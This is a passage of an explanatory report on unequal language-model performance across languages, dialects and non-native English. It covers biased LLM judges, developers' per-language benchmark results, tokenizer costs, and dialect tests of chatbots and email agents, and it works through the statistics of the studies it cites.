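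A larger study found much less bias. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used six language models to review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in two rewritten versions, one in native-sounding English and one in non-native English. The models' scores did not significantly favour either version, but they criticised the presentation of the native-sounding versions slightly less often, by 2.4 percentage points, and praised it more often, by 3.0 points. This may be because scientific papers give a judge more content to assess than short essays do.

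The format of the question can also affect the result. Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate tweets in African American English and standard English for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias against African American English was greater when a model saw both versions side by side than when it rated them separately. The tweets came from the flawed set of pairs that Harvey and colleagues criticised, and the models rated traits such as politeness rather than the quality of an answer. But many evaluations ask a judge to choose between two answers, so the effect of this format is worth testing.

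Mire and colleagues' results also depend on where the dialect text came from. All 17 reward models scored standard English higher than text converted into African American English. With pairs written by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, since most came from the same flawed tweets and the models scored them without a prompt. Still, the difference in results suggests that awkward conversion may partly explain the lower scores for the converted text.

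### Judging text in other languages

A judge can also give scores that are too high. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested judges and reward models on the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Texts in languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

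The usual check on a judge measures how often it prefers the better of two answers in the same language. This check would miss a judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer, because the order of the answers doesn't change. Such a bias matters when a developer sets one pass mark for all languages. In a safety test, one reward model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian, though it ranked pairs well in both languages.

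Other studies suggest that judges can score answers too low. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly scored tutoring answers higher than a GPT-5.2 judge did. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges, including GPT-5.1, pick the correct one of two answers to an exam question. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When the question was in English and the two answers were in different languages, most judges tended to pick the English one whether or not it was right. The test partly measures whether the judge can answer the question itself, but a judge that can't do so can't mark answers reliably either.

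Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency instead. They showed five older models parallel translations of correct answers, in 25 languages in total, and compared the verdicts. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on a scale similar to the one for the Estonian raters. On some tasks, the judges were better than this figure suggests. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers in one dataset but scored only 0.14. When nearly every verdict is "correct", chance alone would produce agreement about 95% of the time, so a few scattered mistakes pull the score down.

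Judges may also miss errors. On the grammar task in M-GATE, the best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and models tended to err by accepting incorrect sentences rather than rejecting correct ones. The linguists had chosen sentences that models find hard, so judges probably do better on ordinary text. But the problem also appears in evaluations of generated text. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The native speakers' average scores for different systems ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. On how well the systems wrote Bashkir, the judges ranked GPT-2 above a much newer Yandex model, while native speakers ranked the Yandex model higher.

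### What a biased judge does to a measured gap

The measured gap is the true gap plus the difference between the judge's errors for the two groups. Suppose a chatbot's answers deserve an average of 4.2 out of 5 in English and 3.7 in Amharic, a true gap of 0.5. If the judge scores English accurately but adds half a point in Amharic, the measured gap is zero. If it instead takes off half a point in Amharic, the measured gap is 1.0. If it adds the same amount in both languages, the measured gap is correct, although all the scores are too high.

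Missed errors have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of the English answers and 25% of the Amharic ones contain a mistake. If the judge catches 90% of the English mistakes but only 40% of the Amharic ones, and never flags a correct answer, it will report error rates of 9% and 10%, a gap of 1 point instead of 15. Collecting more answers won't fix this, because the judge will keep missing mistakes at the same rates, and the confidence interval will only narrow around the wrong figure.

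Judges are more dependable for some kinds of scoring than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly high agreement across languages on whether a model had refused a request about violence, but much less on cultural sensitivity. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compared a judge's scores with people's scores for translations into four Arabic dialects, and they mostly differed by less than a point on average. That may be close enough to separate good translations from bad ones, but it is too imprecise to confirm a gap of half a point. The judge's scores also differed more from people's for the model that translated worst.

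In the translation task used by Burkert and colleagues, a model translates an English sentence into, say, Kinyarwanda and then back into English. Three judges compare the two English versions, so they don't need to read the other language. On 300 examples, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional annotators. The method can't show whether a mistake occurred in the first translation or the second, and it tests translation rather than, for instance, legal advice written in Kinyarwanda.

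For most other tasks, native speakers need to check a sample of the judge's scores in every language, so that the researcher can estimate the judge's error in each. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language model judges in multilingual work and found that 23 had compared the judge with human or reference scores in at least one language, sometimes only English. One paper built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was least needed. Eight papers reported neither a comparison nor a test of the judge's consistency, and three of these judged text in low-resource languages. The review recommends stating who the human raters were and how well they knew the language.

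### Who measures disparate performance

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outside groups. Disparate performance was one of seven topics they looked for, and 121 of the 186 release reports (65%) had nothing on it.

The dataset has 224 entries on disparate performance from developers and 386 from outside groups. These counts understate the difference, because the developers' total seems to include all 186 release reports, even the 121 that don't address disparate performance. No topic has fewer than 186 developer entries. Without those 121 reports, about 103 developer entries would remain. The outside total can also exceed the number of separate studies, since one study that tests ten models can produce ten entries.

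Reuel and colleagues also scored the detail of each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand and interpret the evaluation). On disparate performance, release reports averaged 0.70 for companies and 1.62 for academic developers. Among the larger companies, Cohere averaged 2.0, Google 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67. Across all seven topics, developers averaged 0.77 and outside groups 2.64. The scores measure how fully a report describes a test, so a detailed report of a badly designed test could still get a 3. The search ended in October 2025, so it doesn't cover later models.

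In interviews, people who worked for developers gave commercial reasons for developers' silence about unequal performance. One said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies focus on toxic output because it poses a greater risk to their reputation than unequal performance does.

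## Gaps between languages

Most release reports omit unequal performance, but some developers publish scores by language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for programmers, gives results for four current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU. MMLU is an English multiple-choice exam in subjects from chemistry to law. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English. The table shows six of the page's 14 non-English languages.

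| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Fable 5.2 has almost no gap left between languages on this exam. In 13 of the 14 languages, it scores at least 99.2% of its English score, and it does as well in Arabic as in French. Weaker models have larger gaps, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training. Relative to English, Haiku's score is 1.7 points lower than Fable's in Spanish and 11.5 points lower in Yoruba.

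These percentages are ratios of correct answers, so they can make a large difference in errors look small. If Haiku got 90% of the English questions right, it would score about 78% in Yoruba, and its error rate would be 22%, compared with 10% in English.

The test conditions were also favourable. The models ran at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering, and many users will get a lower setting. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. These made up as much as 1.7% of the questions for a single score, which is about the size of Fable's gap in Yoruba.

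Global-MMLU has 42 languages, but the page covers only 15 of them, including English. For all 42, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Fable 5.1 reports only the average, 94.0%. An average can hide a low score in one language. If 41 languages scored 94.5% and Chichewa 73.5%, the average would still be 94.0%.

Gaps have narrowed quickly. On a 2025 version of the documentation page, Anthropic reported Yoruba scores between 46.1% and 78.9% of the English scores, depending on the model. Those tests used a different translation, which may account for some of the improvement. Newer models are not always better across languages. MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, an article in the translation trade press, reported that in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 improved only marginally on some of its predecessors or did slightly worse.

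The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider gap, citing MEGAVERSE, a 2024 evaluation in 83 languages. Models did substantially worse in low-resource languages and in those with non-Latin scripts. The report also says most experts agree that AI can't perform equally well in languages with much less digital text. The best models now nearly do so on exam questions in Swahili. But MEGAVERSE covered far more languages than Anthropic's page does, and some of the largest gaps may be in languages for which developers don't report results.

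The review also cites a 2025 paper in which Yong and colleagues found that models reason more effectively in high-resource languages. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may widen the gap. Small differences could add up when a model writes out many steps before its answer. If each step had a 99% chance of being right in English and 97% in Yoruba, a 20-step solution would be entirely right 82% of the time in English and 54% in Yoruba. A model could avoid this by reasoning in English and translating only its conclusion, but then a student who reads only Yoruba couldn't check the steps.

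### Seven open models in 63 languages

Anthropic's results cover only its own models on one exam. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. The models had between 3.5 billion and 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two were from the Qwen3.5 family, two from Cohere, two from the Indian company Sarvam, and one was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. None is among the strongest models now available.

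Nine of the 15 benchmarks, including Global-MMLU and INCLUDE (a collection of regional exam questions), mainly test knowledge. The other six test reasoning through school mathematics, reading comprehension and common sense. Five of the 15 focus on Indian languages.

The study sorted languages into five tiers, using a 2020 classification of how much text and other data each language has. The average percentage scores across all seven models were as follows.

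| Tier | Knowledge | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest resources) | 43.2 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 52.7 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 54.2 | 66.7 | 60.4 |
| 5 (most resources) | 68.0 | 71.4 | 69.6 |

Scores rise with each tier. From the bottom tier to the top, they increase by 87% on reasoning tasks and 57% on knowledge tasks, so Uppadhyay and colleagues' statement that scores nearly double in both is fair only for reasoning. The researchers also rescaled scores within each benchmark, since a tier's average could be low merely because its languages appear in harder benchmarks. After rescaling, the order of the tiers stayed the same, and all ten differences between pairs of tiers were statistically significant.

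English is the only language in the top tier, according to a note in the appendix, so the last step compares English with everything else. The rise also recurs in every model, according to the appendix, but Sarvam-30B's average fell from 35.5% in tier 2 to 32.0% in tier 3. The other six models follow the pattern. The largest, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.6% in English and 51.3% in the lowest tier.

The classification also has a tier 0, for languages with even fewer resources, but the study has no results for it. Measuring a language's gap requires a benchmark, and the languages that models handle worst are probably the least likely to have one.

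Uppadhyay and colleagues then checked whether the models scored low in the same languages. For each benchmark, they ranked the languages by each model's scores and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.75. This makes random noise an unlikely explanation for the gaps, but it doesn't rule out bad questions, because a poor Swahili translation would lower the Swahili score of all seven models.

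### Parity indices and uniformly weak models

A common parity index for scores by language is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is the average difference between all pairs of scores (counting each score's zero difference from itself), divided by twice the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2L²μ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the scores for two languages, L is the number of languages and μ is the mean score. A value of 0 means that all languages score the same.

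Suppose a model scores 90, 80 and 70 in three languages. The differences add up to 80, and 2L²μ is 2 × 9 × 80 = 1,440, so G is about 0.056. A model that picks answers at random on four-option questions would score about 25 in every language, so its G would be about 0 and it would count as fairer by this index despite being useless.

Uppadhyay and colleagues criticise most such indices on these grounds, and their results include an example. On knowledge tests, Sarvam-30B averaged 35.4% and Sarvam-105B averaged 59.1%, but the two models' Gini coefficients were almost identical, at 0.110 and 0.108. An index that multiplies the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient gives them different scores, 0.33 and 0.54.

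The researchers also object that a small coefficient can hide a large gap. Qwen3.5-122B had the lowest coefficient on knowledge tests, 0.064, but the difference between its best and worst languages averaged 36% of its mean score. Finally, they object that no index can be used to explain where a gap comes from, which they try to do in the rest of their study.

### Splitting the gap into language, task and model

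Their analysis begins with a simple equation:

score = overall mean + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise

After adjusting for which models took which tests, a language's scores typically differed from the average by 7.8 percentage points for knowledge and 8.8 for reasoning (one standard deviation).

The researchers then added facts about each language that anyone can look up before testing a model. These were its resource tier, script and language family, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The standard deviation of what remained fell to 3.5 points for knowledge and 2.1 for reasoning. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, the share of variance explained for knowledge is about

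1 − (3.5/7.8)² ≈ 0.80.

The study's own estimates, which average over uncertainty in both figures, are 79% for knowledge and 92% for reasoning. The 90% intervals are wide, at 57% to 93% for knowledge and 73% to 99% for reasoning. Some scripts probably have only one language in the sample, and for those the analysis can't separate the script's effect from the language's.

As a check, the researchers trained a different kind of statistical model to predict withheld scores. Its predictions were off by about 4 points on knowledge and 7 on reasoning. But they withheld a language's scores on only one benchmark at a time, so the model could learn from that language's scores on the others. Predicting scores for an entirely new language would be harder.

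A fuller version of the analysis added how many tokens the model uses per word and how similar its internal representations of the language are to those of English, which both depend on the model and the language. It also allowed for combinations, such as a model that is unusually good at one benchmark. The table gives each component's share of the variance.

| Component | Knowledge | Reasoning |
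|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Benchmark and model together | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model's sensitivity to tokens per word | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model and language together | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark and language together | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Language alone | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The 1.5% attributed to language is only the part of language's effect on quality that remains after accounting for the benchmarks and the language features. Uppadhyay and colleagues call their figures shares of total variance, but the table omits the variance those factors already explain. The model's large share of the knowledge variance also depends on the sample, which included a 3.5-billion-parameter model and one 35 times its size.

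A model that does well on one knowledge benchmark usually does well on the others, so an average score is informative. But a model can be good at mathematical reasoning and poor at common-sense reasoning, which a single "multilingual reasoning" score doesn't show.

The component for model and language together means that some models are about 5 points better or worse in a particular language than the measured factors predict. Uppadhyay and colleagues think this is almost certainly due to training data, but they can't check because developers don't disclose the mix of data they use.

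### From training text to tokens

During training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. A language that supplies 0.01% of the text therefore has little influence on the parameters. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, such a language would still have a billion, which may be enough for a model to learn much of its grammar. But many facts that appear thousands of times in English would never appear in that language. Text in related languages can help, as Spanish text does when a model learns Portuguese.

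The shortage also affects the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common method starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, English words soon become single tokens, while words in rarer scripts stay split into several tokens.

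In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three. The Amharic greeting "ሰላም" has three characters, so it takes nine bytes. A tokenizer that had learned no Amharic merges would turn it into nine tokens, while "hello" would probably be one. Most tokenizers do better than this worst case, but a large difference can remain. The following figures are invented but plausible for a short document and its translation.

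| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,000 | 800 |
| Tokens per word | 1.3 | 5 |
| Total tokens | 1,300 | 4,000 |
| Cost at $5 per million tokens | $0.0065 | $0.02 |
| Copies that fit in a 200,000-token context window | 153 | 50 |

In this example, the Amharic user pays three times as much for the same content and can fit only a third as much of it into the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. If the developer also limits replies to 1,000 tokens, an English reply can cover about three-quarters of the document and an Amharic one only a quarter. The Amharic reply is then worse because it is cut short, even if every sentence in it is correct.

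Extra tokens may also make answers less accurate, but this is less clear. In the study by Uppadhyay and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in tokens per word was associated with reasoning scores 5.1 points lower, with a 90% interval from 11.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The effect varied between models by about 6 points in either direction, so for some models it was much larger than the average. The study's measure also suits some languages poorly, because it counts tokens between spaces, and Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words.

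Anthropic advises programmers to submit text in its native script for the best results. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones, so they may get worse results.

### Knowledge that does not cross languages

A model may have learned a fact in English and still fail to produce it in Amharic. Research that Uppadhyay and colleagues cite suggests how this could happen. A language model processes text in layers. The early layers mostly reflect the particular tokens in the prompt, the middle layers depend least on the language, and the late layers prepare output in the language of the reply. If an Amharic question and its English translation produce similar activity in the middle layers, the model can use the same stored fact for both. Otherwise, the model may not retrieve the fact when asked in Amharic. It could also retrieve the fact but fail to express it in Amharic.

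A researcher can change the prompt to test whether a chatbot failed to retrieve a fact or had trouble with the language. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 history questions correctly in English, but only 60 of those 90 in Amharic. The researcher repeats the 30 failed questions in Amharic with the relevant fact included in the prompt. If the chatbot now answers 21 correctly, it could process those questions and write the answers, so the problem was probably retrieval. The other nine failures suggest trouble with the language itself. The researcher can also ask the chatbot to translate each failed question into English before answering. If the answer is then correct, the fact was already available to the chatbot.

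One result from Uppadhyay and colleagues fits the explanation, though they didn't run this experiment. They gave each model the same professionally translated sentences in English and the other languages, and recorded the activity in its middle layer. They measured how consistently sentences that produced similar activity in English also did so in translation. This consistency was the strongest predictor of performance. An increase of one standard deviation went with scores 6.5 points higher on knowledge and 9.4 points higher on reasoning.

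They describe this similarity as the most robust "lever" for reducing gaps, which goes further than their evidence. They did not change the models' training, and they acknowledge that the relationship is only a correlation. More training text in a language could raise both the similarity and the scores. In that case, a developer who forced the internal activity to match without adding text might gain very little. The measure is still useful as a quick check, because it requires translated sentences but no exam in the language.

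### Translated exams and local exams

Translated exams have the advantage of using the same questions in every language, but translation errors alone can create a gap. If 2% of the Yoruba questions were translated so badly that a reader could only guess among four options, someone who knew every answer and read Yoruba perfectly would get three-quarters of those wrong on average, and score 98.5%. Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is also 98.5% of its English score, so translation errors could explain the entire remaining gap.

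Better translators reduce this risk. OpenAI used machine translation for its multilingual tests of GPT-4 and professional translators for those of its later o1 models. But even a correct translation can mislead in the other direction, because it may keep the sentence structure and concepts of the English original. That could make it easier for a model than text written by a Yoruba speaker.

The subject matter is also foreign. MMLU includes questions on American history and law, so a model can earn a high score in Yoruba by knowing about the US Constitution and still not know Nigerian tenancy law. Models' knowledge of everyday culture also varies greatly by country.

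Benchmark questions can end up in training data. Bengio and colleagues warn that this inflates scores, because a model may have memorised the answers. If the English version of an exam appears online more often than the Yoruba version, English scores could be inflated more, which would exaggerate the gap between the two languages.

Questions from local exams need no translation and test more relevant knowledge. INCLUDE takes its questions from academic and professional exams in 44 languages. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported an average of 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The lower score on INCLUDE could reflect weaker knowledge of local subjects, harder questions or the different mix of languages.

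Questions in a local exam also vary in difficulty between languages, as they do in M-GATE's grammar task. Uppadhyay and colleagues combined translated and local benchmarks. Their analysis can adjust for unusually hard questions in a language on one test, but if that language's questions are harder on most tests, the difference will look like an effect of the language itself.

One solution is to write questions in every language and translate each set into all the others. Every language then gets the same mixture of local and foreign subjects, and researchers can check whether questions are harder in translation. This is expensive, since 15 languages would require 210 translations, 14 for each set.

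Even that exam would mostly test reading. A model can pick option C in Yoruba without writing a sentence of it, so a score near 99% of its English score doesn't mean the second tenant would get a good letter in Yoruba. Uppadhyay and colleagues also ran three benchmarks that require writing, two in translation and one in summarisation. Their analysis of these covered only 12 Indian languages, nearly all in different scripts, which they concluded were too few to explain the differences between the languages.

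## Gaps between dialects and for non-native writers

A model's English score usually measures its performance in standard English, because that is what exam writers use. Someone who writes Indian or African American English, or who learned English as an adult, may get worse answers from the same model. Other languages have this problem too, though most of the detailed evidence is about English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) tests for it in Vietnamese, and its review of earlier work includes a benchmark covering 281 language varieties.

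### A shopping chatbot and a missing verb

Rufus, Amazon's chatbot, answers shoppers' questions about products. Harvey and colleagues tested it in 2025 through the mobile app, as a customer would. They started with 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" When a question was about a specific product, they picked the product at random from the first page of search results.

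The researchers used the rule-based converter Multi-VALUE to put 30 questions into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard version. They then wrote each version at four levels of formality: unchanged, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and with typos added. This made 720 prompts (30 questions × 6 versions of English × 4 levels of formality). They entered the prompts by hand and cleared the chat history after each one. Rufus gave the same answer whenever a prompt was repeated, so they asked each only once.

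They marked whether each answer was unsure, for instance because it requested more details, and whether it was wrong. When a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", Rufus's answer described them as known for their vintage look. Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often for Indian and Singaporean English than for standard English, and wrong answers significantly more often for those two and African American English. Typos made the problem worse.

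Omitting the verb "to be" had a particularly large effect. African American and Singaporean English allow this, as in "This jacket machine washable?" On questions about a specific product, Rufus was wrong for 6 of the 108 prompts that kept the verb (6%) and 25 of the 36 that omitted it (69%). It searched for other products instead of answering. Perhaps questions without the verb look too much like search queries.

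These 144 prompts are variants of only six questions, each written in six varieties at four levels of formality. The 36 prompts without a verb probably come from nine converted sentences, each written in four ways. Treating them as 36 independent tests would greatly overstate the precision of the 69%. The difference is still too large, and the failure too consistent, to be due to chance, but the rate could be quite different for other products.

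Testing by hand is slow, so Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus. They gave GPT-4o-mini a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own, and ran 1,620 prompts through it. The copy also gave unsure answers more often to dialect prompts, and it matched the real Rufus on whether an answer was unsure more than 90% of the time. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because two systems that each gave unsure answers at random 5% of the time would agree on about 90% of prompts. The copy had no access to product pages, so it couldn't be used to test whether answers were correct.

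### Exam questions in six varieties of English

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the same converter on tens of thousands of questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU. The converter changed the questions but not the answer options. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models tested. The first row gives its percentage score in standard English, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

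| | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 87.7 | 97.7 | 71.5 |
| Chicano English | −0.5 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| Appalachian English | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Southern English | −1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| African American English | −1.9 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Indian English | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Singaporean English | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The other two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, mostly lost somewhat more on BoolQ. The largest loss on that test was 5.6 points, for Mistral in Singaporean English.

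The 6.1-point loss for Chicano English is misleading because the standard score covers all the questions, while each dialect score covers only those that the converter changed. For Chicano English, that was 58% of MMLU, and those questions seem to be harder in any variety. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.4% on them in Chicano English, and it still correctly answered 95.2% of the ones it had got right in standard English. Its standard English score on the same questions was therefore at most 65.4/0.952, or about 68.7%, so the real loss was no more than 3.3 points. The difference in coverage matters much less for Indian and Singaporean English, because the converter changed nearly every question.

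Pan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, a loss of up to about 20%, measured only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. On MMLU, Gemma got 21.6% of those questions wrong when they were reworded in Singaporean English. But its overall score stayed at 34.1%, because it now correctly answered about as many questions that it had got wrong in standard English. Picking at random would score 25%, so Gemma was often guessing, and the rewording changed its guesses.

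The same calculation shows a smaller shortfall for GPT-4o-mini. Out of every 1,000 MMLU questions, it answered 715 correctly in standard English. In Singaporean English, it got about 80 of these wrong but answered about 52 others correctly, leaving it with 28 fewer correct answers. This net loss is a better measure of the performance gap than the 80 lost answers alone, which show how unstable the model is when the wording changes. Rewording a question within standard English would probably also change some answers from right to wrong or wrong to right.

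The researchers also applied grammatical rules one at a time. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, while moving a phrase such as "in the morning" to the front of the sentence lowered it in all three models. They looked more closely at three rules: "it's" in place of "there's", omitting "to be" before a noun, and "y'all". Where one of these rules applied, it accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost from applying the whole dialect. Nine of the 20 rules with significant effects occur in more than one dialect.

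### Reasoning problems rewritten by speakers

A converter changes little besides grammar. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in coding, maths, logic and planning. The speakers checked one another's versions for naturalness, and other people checked that no numbers or conditions were missing.

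Averaged over all the models, the share of correct answers fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. The models date from 2024, so these figures are out of date, but they show that the size of the drop varied by model. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%.

Most of GPT-4o's gap came from one task, working out how long a job takes when some steps can happen at the same time. Its score there dropped from 78.3% to 31.2%. These problems made up a fifth of the test, so they account for about 9.3 of the 11.6 points. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step shrank its overall gap to 4.3 points but widened the older GPT-4's gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

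Lin and colleagues also used rules to add dialect features to the standard problems, which lowered scores less than the speakers' versions did. Converted text can therefore understate a gap, although it overstated BERT's gap for Indian English. The speakers' versions differ in conversational style as well as grammar, as real users' prompts would, and this may explain why they are harder for models.

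### Email assistants

Newer models still have some of these gaps. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test systems that handle email, with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra as the main model. In EnronQA, the model answers questions about an archive of messages. In ToolTalk and WorkBench, it is an agent that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for instance to send or delete a message.

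The researchers rewrote each request in four varieties of English and in several styles, and kept names, addresses and times unchanged. The table shows the percentage score for the original requests and the change in points for some of the rewritten ones. The three benchmarks define success differently, so their columns aren't comparable.

| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
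| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Indirect request | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal request | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |

All four dialect losses on EnronQA were statistically significant, as were two on ToolTalk and one on WorkBench, though without a correction for the number of tests. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so a loss of 8.7 points is about four conversations.

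These figures describe a deliberate worst case. Chen and colleagues set the converter to apply dialect features at the greatest density linguists have documented, instead of at its usual rates, and few people write like that. A language model checked that each dialect version kept the meaning of the original request. The researchers checked 120 rewritten requests themselves, but only ones rewritten for style, not dialect, so some of the dialect versions may be harder to understand than anything a speaker would write.

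In EnronQA, the system first searches for relevant emails and then answers from them. With dialect requests, it found the right email 0.9 points less often and answered correctly 3.0 points less often. Most of the loss therefore arose after the search, when the model had the right email but still gave a wrong answer.

Indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants, lowered agents' performance more than dialect did on ToolTalk and WorkBench, and formal requests mostly did too. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that agents made fell by about 11 percentage points for indirect requests and 10 for formal ones. The agents didn't take more wrong actions in response to either style. Chen and colleagues give this breakdown for style, not dialect, but it suggests how users could get poor service without noticing, since an assistant can skip a step and still send a fluent reply.

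gpt-5.6-terra had the highest scores on EnronQA and ToolTalk, but it had significant losses in six of the eight dialect tests on them. The smaller gpt-5.4-mini had significant losses in four, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had none.

### Non-native English and the quality of replies

Unlike a dialect, learners' English doesn't follow one community's grammar. A learner may misspell words, have a limited vocabulary, or have trouble organizing an argument. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to find out which of these problems lower the quality of a chatbot's reply.

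The FABLE dataset contains 190,911 English prompts for writing tasks such as drafting an email or summarising an argument. A language model, Qwen3-32B, produced them from requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese. It translated each request several times, imitating writers of different skill levels. It followed a scale that teachers use for learners' essays, with scores from 1 to 4 for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). At the lowest level, one prompt begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

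Thirty-four open-weight models answered the same sample of 5,000 prompts. A language model judge rated the replies from 1 to 5. It saw a good translation of the original request in place of the clumsy prompt, so bad spelling in the prompt couldn't put it off. The researchers then fitted this equation:

quality = constant + *a* × content + *b* × vocabulary + *c* × grammar + *d* × mechanics + *e* × log₁₀(model size) + controls

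The controls are prompt length, reply length and model family. Organization is left out because its scores were too closely related to the others to separate their effects. One more point in a single skill was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 in reply quality (coefficients *a* to *d*), with content and mechanics having the largest effects. Using a model ten times as large was associated with a gain of about 0.21 (*e*).

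A difference of 0.14 on a five-point scale is hard to notice in one reply, but learners tend to be weak in several respects at once. If the equation holds across the whole scale, a prompt scored 4 in all four respects would get a reply about 0.8 to 1.4 points better than one scored 1 in all four. This could be an underestimate, because controlling for reply length excludes any harm from getting a shorter answer.

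### Spelling errors and weak organization

A grammar checker found no systematic increase in spelling or grammatical errors in the models' replies when the prompts were less fluent. But replies to prompts with weak organization or a narrow vocabulary tended to have the same weaknesses. Someone who asks for a cover letter in a jumbled paragraph of simple words may therefore get a letter that is correctly spelled but jumbled and simply worded. Simple words can help a learner who is reading for information, but they don't help when the learner has to send the letter to an employer.

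According to the appendix, the evidence for this mirroring comes from only three models, none of which is among the 34. Zhou and colleagues measured the organization and vocabulary of replies from Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Prompts with better grammar and mechanics also tended to get replies with slightly lower scores, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that models imitate everything except errors.

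### Whether a weak prompt simply says less

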